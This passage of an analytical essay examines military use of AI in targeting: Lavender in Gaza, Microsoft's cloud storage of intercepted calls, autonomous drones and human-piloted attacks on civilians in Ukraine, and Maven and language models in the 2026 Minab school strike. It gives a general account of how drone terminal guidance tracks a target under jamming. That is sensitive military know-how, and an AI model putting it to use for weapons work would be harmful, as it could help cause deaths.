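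The 10 percent error rate is also less certain than it looks. If the sample had 300 people, chance would leave a range of roughly 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. Moving the threshold matters more than this sampling error. If the 10,000 highest-scoring people included 500 mistakes, and the next 10,000, whose evidence is weaker, included 2,500, lowering the threshold to take in both groups would double the list and raise the error rate from 5 to 15 percent. A sample checked at one threshold is therefore weak evidence about the names added when commanders wanted more. The analysts were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, and if they used the term as loosely as the trainers did, they may have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified.

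A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. Killing 15 civilians for each of 37,000 targets would have meant 555,000 deaths, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population, without any strike exceeding the limit. Nothing close to this happened, but the rule would not have prevented it.

### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces reject most of this. In an account published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes three human decisions before a strike. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The commander must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike separately. The IDF says neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for choosing a target. It describes the Gospel as a tool that only suggests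 objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says both tools make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes.

In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that a clear majority of its munitions were guided, and that its aircraft calculated precise release points for the others. It said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also blamed Hamas for fighting from homes, hospitals and schools, and the magazine's sources agreed to some extent. At least one source also accepted the legal rule that an army may attack members of an enemy's armed wing, calling this clearly legitimate, but objected to the number of civilians the army was willing to kill along with them.

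Much of the IDF's account concerns what its regulations require, whereas the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if commanders told officers to skip steps that the regulations demanded. But the IDF also made a claim about the software itself, telling the Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The Guardian's *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (2024) quotes a speaker on Unit 8200's technology, who explains that when the unit knows only some members of a group, its "data science magic powder" can find the rest. The head of the unit's AI centre also told an audience in 2023 that it ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. His account makes it hard to believe that the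 unit had only a database, although he was talking about an operation in 2021 and so doesn't prove how officers later used Lavender.

The IDF's description of the Gospel has also become more modest. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

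The officers' evidence also has gaps. One said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, but others dated the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. They may have worked in different rooms under different orders. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. The army presumably has records of how long each approval took, and publishing them would do much to settle the argument about the 20 seconds.

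### What came out later

The claim about permitted deaths has the strongest support from other sources. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules but maintained that they were lawful.

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database that, as of that May, listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 dead. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* infers that 83 percent of the dead were civilians. That figure assumes that everyone the army had not listed as a fighter was a civilian, so it may miss fighters whom nobody identified. The IDF disputed the figures. The percentage also covers every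 kind of attack, including ground fighting, so it does not measure Lavender's error rate. Still, it is hard to reconcile with careful strikes on known fighters.

Abraham and Rachel Szor then made a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Some described hearing families through hacked phones before clearing a strike. The film adds witnesses but is not fully independent of the earlier reporting, because the magazine had already published some of the testimony. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) objects that the film presents a system for limiting casualties as deliberate mass killing, and that its witnesses may not have known first-hand about the decisions they describe. It is fair to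 ask whether an analyst has first-hand knowledge of cabinet policy, but the objection has less force against an officer who describes approving strikes himself.

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. A United Nations commission has called the wider campaign a genocide, which Israel denies. Abraham told Reuters that he doubted Israel would bring anyone to justice for the civilian deaths without outside pressure.

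### A stamp for the machine, or a faster policy?

The officers' words suggest that they were merely approving a machine's choices. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human". At the level of individual names, this is control by machines. When a man died because his brother had lent him a phone, no person had concluded that he was a fighter. Automation bias may have played some part, but it is hardly needed to explain the officers' behaviour, because they said they had been told to treat Lavender's output as an order.

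The other reading is that commanders had a policy and the software helped them carry it out faster. They chose to target every member of Hamas's armed wing, to attack them at home and to accept up to 15 or 20 other deaths in each attack. This reading explains more of what the officers described. When the limit fell to five, B. found it very hard to attack, although nothing suggests that the software had changed. When commanders wanted more names, the threshold was lowered. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. A volunteer told the London Review of Books that his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war started, partly because its commander wanted a success to show the military leadership. People the unit had only been watching became possible targets.

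The two readings are compatible because commanders roughly controlled how many people would die but left much of the choice of which people to the software. A more accurate Lavender would have helped the man with the borrowed phone, but not the children of a correctly identified fighter. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics of military AI should specify which system they mean. That advice is useful here because the systems did harm in different ways. Lavender could be wrong about who a man was, and the program that counted residents could be wrong about how many people were in his house, but Where's Daddy? did the most harm to families when it worked correctly.

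It is less clear how much of the killing depended on AI. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without it. But air forces destroyed whole cities in the 1940s without computers, and Netanyahu's reported outburst does not suggest that he would have waited for a list. Ben Daniel's point about approval is stronger. The army's procedures required a target for each strike, and slow human analysis had limited the number of targets. The commander of Unit 8200 called this a "human bottleneck". Nobody had designed the bottleneck to protect civilians, but it probably did. The software removed it while still providing a name and a file to justify each strike.

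B. offered the best defence of the software. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." An angry analyst might well invent a reason to bomb someone. But people still set the threshold and the number of permitted deaths, and their anger could affect both. B. himself described the early atmosphere as vindictive.

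Officers could in principle have refused, but the film's directors found almost none who did. Rejecting one name would have changed little, because there were thousands more on the lists. Responsibility was also easy to pass along. A pilot could say that he had received only coordinates, an analyst that he had followed the protocol, and a commander that his staff had checked the sample.

### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

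All of this required extensive information about people not suspected of anything. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes another tool, which used mobile phones to monitor whether Gaza's residents had evacuated an area, and drew on personal data about them that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. The Guardian's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2025) reported that Unit 8200 had also used intercepted Palestinian communications to build a language model similar to ChatGPT.

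In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that since 2022 the unit had stored many recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud service. The project's internal slogan was "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch data centres held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. Sources said officers had used the archive to prepare air strikes in Gaza, and some also said it had prevented attacks on Israelis.

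Ordinary wiretapping starts with a suspect, but an archive of everybody's calls lets an officer pick someone first and search their past calls for a justification afterwards. One source said the unit sometimes justified arrests in the West Bank this way. Dubarle had imagined a state that knew its people's average psychology, whereas Israel could listen to people individually, and the Palestinians under its control had no vote in its elections and no practical way to opt out. Such an archive gives the state power over people even if it never uses the recordings, since anyone who suspects the army is listening has to be careful on the phone.

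Microsoft had announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it said it had not known what the unit was storing, and hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. For the review, Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not look at the recordings, because its privacy rules protect customers' data.

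Unlike the officers, Microsoft had refused, but only after journalists told it what its customer was doing. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including for cybersecurity. By then, according to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre, and it reportedly planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

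## Drones in Ukraine, self-guided and human-piloted

Drone pilots in Ukraine usually watch the people they attack on live video, close enough to make out a shopping bag, whereas the Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender's lists for attack rarely saw the people on them. The drone attacks that United Nations investigators have documented most thoroughly came from pilots who could see their targets. Much of the worry about autonomy, however, concerns drones that can finish an attack after the pilot has lost the picture, as some in Ukraine now can.

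Most of the drones are small, cheap "first-person-view" (FPV) craft, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, puts their speed at over 100 kilometres an hour and their range at about 30 kilometres, up from about ten a year earlier. Ukraine bought thousands in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, and by 2025 its factories could make 4.5 million a year.

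### Why jamming favours software

An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link to receive the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer drowns out the commands by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter and a jammer on a tank have the same power, and the drone is ten kilometres from the pilot and 100 metres from the tank, the noise reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger than the commands. Pilots can change frequency or relay the signal through a second drone, but the other side then adapts its jammers. The link may also fail without jamming if the drone drops behind trees or a hill as it dives.

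Both armies have found two ways around radio jamming. One is a long fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it. Jammers can't block the cable, so the pilot keeps full control until impact, though the cable adds weight and may snag or break. The other is software that can complete the attack without the pilot. The cable lets armies counter jamming without autonomy, but software weighs almost nothing and a manufacturer can copy it onto every drone it makes.

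### An attack with terminal guidance

Suppose a pilot finds a supply truck on a road behind enemy lines. When the drone is about a kilometre away, the pilot places a square over the truck on the screen and presses a switch. The software stores the image inside the square. In each new frame of video, it finds the patch that best matches the stored image, measures how far that patch is from where it should be in the picture, and steers the drone to correct the difference. It also keeps updating the stored image, since the truck looks different from 50 metres away.

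A few seconds later the drone comes within range of a jammer and the pilot's screen turns to static. The software needs only the camera, so the drone keeps following the truck and hits it.

After choosing a target, the pilot can normally call off the attack while the link works, but nobody can once it fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside the truck or for the driver to climb out with his hands raised.

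Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and they often can't see where it will land, so terminal guidance may well be an improvement on artillery. But unlike a shell, a drone under terminal guidance can switch targets in flight. After the pilot chooses a truck, the software has to identify it again in each video frame. If the truck passes behind a bus, the software may start following the bus instead.

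The pilot may also contribute less to the initial choice of target than the word "marked" suggests. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, and without the operator"), quote an admirer of the AI that Ukrainian forces use, who says that "you might not even see this target", but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and is already guiding the drone with a little square. If the software draws the square first, the pilot is approving a recommendation about something that may still be a few pixels wide, which leaves room for automation bias, as it did for the Patriot crews in 2003.

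### How far autonomy has gone

Reliable figures are scarce, but Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew needs an average of almost seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it. The estimate did not come from a trial, and crews may have saved their better drones for targets they expected to hit. Even if the true gain is half as large, armies have a strong reason to buy the software.

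Pilots were still flying most drones by hand in 2025. That July, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, less than one for every hundred FPV drones that Ukrainian factories could produce. Other companies were selling similar kits, so the total share of drones with guidance kits was higher. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reported that AI was helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator.

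It is harder to establish whether any drone in Ukraine now selects its own targets in combat. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already done so on a small scale. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for targets and choose among them by itself. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), the strategist Jean-Marc Rickli says that AI drones in general can attack a target "that was not predetermined".

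These are mostly claims about what the drones can do. Investigators who recover a wreck can find the computer and perhaps the software, but they may not be able to tell whether the software chose the target or a pilot marked it before the link failed. A company has a reason to exaggerate its product, and Ukrainian intelligence has a reason to stress the threat. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) still described full autonomy as a goal that the two sides were racing towards. Drones have probably picked their own targets in Ukraine at least occasionally, but the public evidence doesn't link any particular death to such a choice.

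### The red zone

The evidence about human pilots is much better. Russian forces captured the southern city of Kherson in 2022 and withdrew across the Dnipro River that November. From July 2024, their drone pilots on the left bank systematically attacked civilians on the Ukrainian-held right bank, according to *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine.

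The commission interviewed victims, witnesses, medical staff and officials. It also collected the attackers' videos, which Russian Telegram channels had been posting almost daily, some with background music. Investigators worked out where many of the videos had been filmed and identified people in them. They found no soldiers or military equipment at the times and places of the attacks they investigated. The commission's second report on the attacks, in October 2025, covered a larger area and reached a further legal conclusion.

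| | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 91 | 226 |
| Videos the commission located | 124 | 247 |
| Length of the affected area | over 100 km | over 300 km |
| Civilians killed | 146 | over 200 |
| Civilians injured | 1,405 | over 2,000 |
| Crimes against humanity | Murder | Murder and forcible transfer |

The October totals for interviews and videos also cover a separate inquiry into deportations. The casualty figures come from Ukrainian authorities, and those in the first column go up only to 10 March 2025.

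A 23-year-old woman cycling from the suburb of Antonivka noticed a drone following her and tried to get away. The drone dropped an explosive that injured her leg, and a Telegram channel posted the video with a smiley face. *Deadly Drones* records the account of a 68-year-old man who got out of his car in Antonivka when he saw a drone behind it. He pulled at his grey hair to show he was old, then raised his hands to show he was unarmed, but the pilot bombed him.

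The pilots also attacked buses, ambulances and houses. In many cases the commission investigated, one drone broke a hole in a roof, a second dropped an explosive through it, and others hovered overhead to keep people from putting out the fire. One woman stopped hanging her laundry outside because it would show that somebody lived there.

The Telegram channels had posted a map with about 45 square kilometres marked in red. They warned that any vehicle inside was a legitimate target and wrote of civilians on foot that "any movement is a target". The pilots applied this rule themselves, while the colonel with the armed towers had software apply a similar one.

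### Murder, terror and flight

The commission concluded that the individual attacks were war crimes, because the pilots had intentionally attacked civilians. It classed publishing videos of people dying as another war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. To find crimes against humanity, it also had to show that the attacks were widespread or systematic and followed a policy. It inferred the policy from how long the attacks had lasted and how similar they were, and because it knew of no Russian attempt to stop them. The units involved all belonged to one command, the "Dnepr" Group of Forces. In July 2025 its commander briefed Russia's defence minister on a system for using drones "according to a unified plan".

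The commission, which is not a court and cannot convict anyone, based its finding of forcible transfer on what happened to the population. Shops, pharmacies and bus services closed, firefighters and repair crews could not work, and thousands of people left. Local authorities described some areas as almost empty. Those who stayed were mainly old, unable to move easily, too poor to leave or looking after someone. People posting on the Telegram channels had been telling residents to leave since August 2024, so the commission had good reason to conclude that the attacks were meant partly to drive them out.

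Russia denies targeting civilians. It does not recognise the commission, and had left 39 written requests unanswered when the commission reported in March 2026. It also accuses Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in the Russian-occupied part of the region. The commission tried to check this but could not enter the area, and the former residents it interviewed had not seen such attacks themselves. The accusation may be partly true. The UN monitors attributed 89 percent of the civilian casualties they had counted from short-range drones to Russian attacks on government-held territory, and the other 11 percent occurred elsewhere. They had no Ukrainian footage to examine because nobody had published any.

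The commission's main reports in 2026 covered other subjects, including deported children and attacks on Ukraine's energy supply, but the drone attacks continued. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that civilian casualties near the front reached a monthly record in June 2026, with 89 people killed and 588 injured, and that short-range drones caused most of these casualties.

### Full control and no protection

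The drone pilots who attacked people in Kherson understood their weapon, directed it, and could have stopped at any point before releasing the explosive. They could see their victims clearly and often had time to follow them down a street. They met the technical conditions that people usually have in mind when they ask for human control, but this did not protect the victims. Control even allowed the pilots to wait for passengers to open a car door before dropping the explosive.

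The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or hatred. Kherson may be the best example for his argument. A drone with reliable instructions to spare cyclists would have spared the woman from Antonivka. But the drone would get its instructions from the same army, and "attack anything that moves in this area" is much easier to program than "spare civilians". Software could also make the attacks worse, because jamming is one of the few defences people near the river have, and a drone with terminal guidance is much harder to jam in its last seconds.

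Some governments want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban could prevent autonomous drones from creating a red zone, but it would not apply to the human-piloted drones that created the existing one.

It is unclear how freely a pilot could have refused. The commission's March 2026 report described interviews with 85 deserters from the Russian forces, most of whom spoke of violence by commanders. Some commanders had beaten soldiers, tied them to trees or shot them for refusing to join hopeless assaults. That evidence concerns assaults rather than drone units, and the mocking posts do not read like the work of reluctant men. DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the drones, tried to avoid supplying the war by suspending its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and barring its dealers from selling there. Microsoft could switch off a customer's cloud account, but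 DJI's drones still reached both armies.

*Deadly Drones* also found that men made up about two-thirds of the civilian casualties from short-range drones. In the Kherson region, their usual share for other weapons was 50 to 55 percent. Men spending more time outdoors does not easily explain the difference, because shells should then have hit more of them too. The UN monitors suggest that pilots assumed men were soldiers. If so, some pilots watching live video took much the same shortcut as the Israeli officers who checked only whether a target was male.

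### Points for hits

Ukraine uses software to influence what its own pilots attack. In spring 2025 the government launched the Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a scheme that Khomenko compares to a video game in *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators*. The head of the agency behind it said, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." A unit that hits a Russian soldier or vehicle submits the footage. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If officials confirm the hit, the unit receives points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market.

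About 95 percent of drone units have joined Ukraine's points-for-kills programme, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* reports that units ordered more than 500,000 drones with points in less than a year. Orders across the whole programme totalled over 33 billion hryvnias, or roughly $740 million.

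The points awarded for each kind of target give crews an incentive to choose some targets over others. An illustration published at the launch showed a burning tank with the caption "+40 points". By August 2025, a tank was worth only eight points and a drone pilot 25, a battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Suppose a crew has one drone left and has spotted both. If the pilot is worth 25 points and the tank 40, the pilot is the better choice only if the crew is at least 1.6 times as likely to hit him as the tank. If the tank is worth eight, the pilot is the better choice even if the crew is only a third as likely to hit him. The ministry can therefore send hundreds of crews after different targets by changing the points for one kind of target, without giving any crew an order.

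Wiener's warning about war-game scores applies to these points too. A crew might attack a lone soldier in a field rather than an ammunition store it cannot film. Units on quiet parts of the front may earn few points and then lack drones when an attack comes. The ministry seems to know about some of these problems. dev.ua reports that the ministry has extended the rewards to reconnaissance and ground-robot missions, and hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* mentions a plan to make points depend on the range of the hit. As with the trucks in Laos, the scheme can still reward only what somebody can count, but the videos should make exaggeration harder than it was for the aircrews there.

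Ministers and officers use the scheme's software to steer soldiers. They set the point values, and the software adds up the points. Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched the scheme as digital minister and now runs the defence ministry, says it has changed how units approach the war. Commanders still give orders, and a crew may ignore the points if it is willing to go without the equipment, including drones that help keep the unit alive. But the scheme also shifts some power from the ministry to the units. They used to take whatever the ministry sent them, and now they can choose much of their equipment themselves.

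### Surrendering to a drone

The points also affect what happens to soldiers who surrender. The BBC reported in July 2025 that a unit earned about ten times as many points for capturing a Russian soldier as for killing one. Ukraine wants prisoners it can exchange for its own captured soldiers.

Soldiers were surrendering to drones before the scheme existed. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut, under attack from Ukrainian drones, gestured to one of them to plead for his life. The Ukrainians spared him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He followed it under fire from his own side and reached the Ukrainian lines. The Wall Street Journal later interviewed him in captivity.

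The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they are surrendering. A small drone cannot guard or search anyone, so a soldier surrendering to one has to walk across the battlefield and hope that the pilot does not attack. Ground robots may make such surrenders more common. They carried out more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions for Ukraine in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026).

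The soldier at Bakhmut and the old man in Antonivka both appealed to someone watching through a camera, but only the soldier was spared. If a drone with terminal guidance had already locked onto the soldier and lost its link, nobody would have seen his gestures. Software might learn to recognise raised hands, but it would also have to handle a soldier who raises them as a trick, or who is too badly wounded to raise them.

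## Maven and the school strike in the Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The pilot who spared a Russian soldier near Bakhmut could see his gestures, but a crew that fires a Tomahawk normally never sees the target. The missile flies to a position that other people chose earlier, so the safety of anyone there depends on the records used to choose it. The American forces had an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven, and people have argued since the strike about whether software or its users caused the mistake.

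### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out vehicles and people in drone footage, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a program supplied by the data company Palantir for finding targets and planning strikes.

Suppose an officer is looking for missile launchers in a valley. A satellite image shows fresh tracks, a radar has picked up something nearby, and an informant has mentioned a convoy. Maven combines these in one picture, so the officer can see that all three point to the same barn. It can then suggest the barn as a target, rank it against others, and work out which weapon to use and how much fuel the mission needs. The officer plans the strike by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that this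 takes minutes instead of hours or days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a decision-support program that identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them.

The language model's role is less clear. Albergotti writes that models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

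These may be three descriptions of the same work. If Claude summarises forty reports about the barn and Maven then puts the barn on the officer's list, whether Claude suggested it is partly a matter of wording. But a summary can do harm without suggesting anything, for instance by leaving out the one report that a family has moved in. In June the Trump administration said in a court case that it had also used Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, 2026).

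### One target every 86 seconds

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This average measures the pace of the strikes, but it is very weak evidence of how long anyone spent checking each target.

Many teams work at once, and much of their work happens before the first missile launch. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers also recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 100 reviewers each worked 20 hours during that period on 1,000 targets, each target would get two hours of review. With ten reviewers, each would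 get 12 minutes. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual time per target.

The pace could still have harmed the review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check the intelligence. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at newer evidence, because someone who spends two hours comparing an old database entry with an equally old photograph will probably approve the entry.

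By the end of the first month the number of targets had reached 13,000, or about 430 a day, a rate similar to Israel's in the first weeks in Gaza. In July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. They could hardly have learned this from Maven, which wasn't designed to judge whether hitting another target would help win the war.

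### What happened in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("good tree") school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, within the same outer wall, in a building that had once belonged to the base. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images from 2013 show the two as a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The American targeting database still listed the site as military, information that was about ten years out of date.

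Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an official as saying that a U.S. analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. That finding did not reach the people who developed targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a missed note and computer systems that did not communicate with each other.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a school day. Staff in Minab phoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many families had not yet arrived when the first missile struck. One teacher put the time at around 11:16 and said a second missile followed in less than a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room for safety, and that the second missile hit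 that area.

Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people who died, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, but in April the county prosecutor reduced the total to 156, including 73 boys and 47 girls. Boys studied on the ground floor of the school and girls on the floor above, although O'Connor calls it all-girls. The number of missiles is still uncertain. Airwars counts at least two, while an Iranian education official said there were three.

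In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States "acted wilfully", with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission faulted the Americans for aiming at the building without properly checking what it was, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence". The finding does not mean that anyone knew the building was a school and attacked it for that reason. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

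The finding is not legally binding, and the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," but he later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible.

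### Old data, skipped warnings and lost staff

Nearly every account of the strike starts with the outdated entry. This explanation has the best support, from satellite images, unnamed officials and the human rights groups whose work the UN mission reviewed. The entry explains why the building was on the target list, but not why it wasn't removed before the strike.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date and needed checking again. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", because commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is right, the software was correct on the most important point, that its data could not be trusted, and the commanders did the opposite of what automation bias would predict.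 The crew of the *Vincennes* also had correct information, the airliner's true altitude, on a console and did not use it, but the commanders had more time to check.

This account depends on anonymous sources, though it fits well with the other reporting about old data. How specific the alerts were also matters. Officers would have little excuse for ignoring a warning that this particular building needed checking. But if the platform put the same warning on thousands of entries, they had probably learned to click past it, and some of the fault would lie with whoever designed the platform.

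Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which the Trump administration ended in 2025. The programme called for closer study of where civilians were before an attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also sharply cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, who had led its work on assessing civilian harm, said the cuts stopped it from updating the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

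The mistake predated the cuts. The analyst spotted the school around 2019, before the programme existed, and Bryant said that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. A larger staff might have corrected the Minab entry in time, or might have spent the year on other entries. Still, a government that knows its list of schools is unreliable and dismisses the people correcting it has chosen to accept more mistakes of this kind.

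### The case against the software

O'Connor also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that American officials have given to the press. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, reject this. They say the base would have been a "deliberate target", which people had selected long in advance from satellite images and other intelligence, and that the AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. On this account, human analysts made the error and it carried over into Maven.

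Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made such a mistake, because an internet search would have found the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. But this argument can also count against the software, because the school went unnoticed even though a system that included a language model for reading documents was in use. Perhaps nobody asked the model about the site, or it could not search the open internet from a military network, or it read about the school and left it out of a summary. Only the last would be a failure by the model. The sources described how the Americans usually choose fixed targets, which is good evidence about Minab only if commanders followed the usual procedure that week.

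The companies have said little that would settle the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may well be true, but the military's findings are still secret, and the public has seen very little evidence of any kind. In June Dario Amodei, whose company was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, said that a human makes the final decision. According to The Next Web's report that month, he also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The procedure he described could have been followed exactly at Minab, since a human presumably approved the school as a target.

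Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, seems to make the strongest case for giving AI some of the blame. In his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he told O'Connor that AI which simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". Maven could have done this without inventing a target. If it let planners prepare 1,000 strikes in the time they once needed for 100, they could act on ten times as many old entries before anyone rechecked them. People would still have made the original mistake and skipped the warning, but the software would have made it practical to attack so much so quickly.

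### The records that could settle it

Investigators could separate many of these possibilities if they had the system's records:

| Record | What would suggest a software error | What would suggest a human error |
|---|---|---|
| History of the target's entry | Maven proposed the building itself | Analysts listed it years ago and nobody removed it |
| Log of warnings | No alert appeared for this site | An alert appeared and an officer dismissed it |
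| Requests to language models | A summary omitted a report of the school | Nobody asked, or someone ignored the answer |
| Comparison of satellite images | Software compared them and missed the fence | Nobody ordered a comparison |

Albergotti's military experts did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison in the last row. Investigators could also rerun Maven on the data it had on 27 February. If it ranked the building highly, they could correct the entry and repeat the test. If the building then dropped off the list, that would point to bad data, but if it stayed on, something would be wrong with the software.

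Central Command, whose forces carried out the strikes, controls much of this evidence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two quick damage assessments indicated American responsibility within a week. The usual third stage, a Defense Intelligence Agency review of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. One source blamed "damage control". A year earlier, the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

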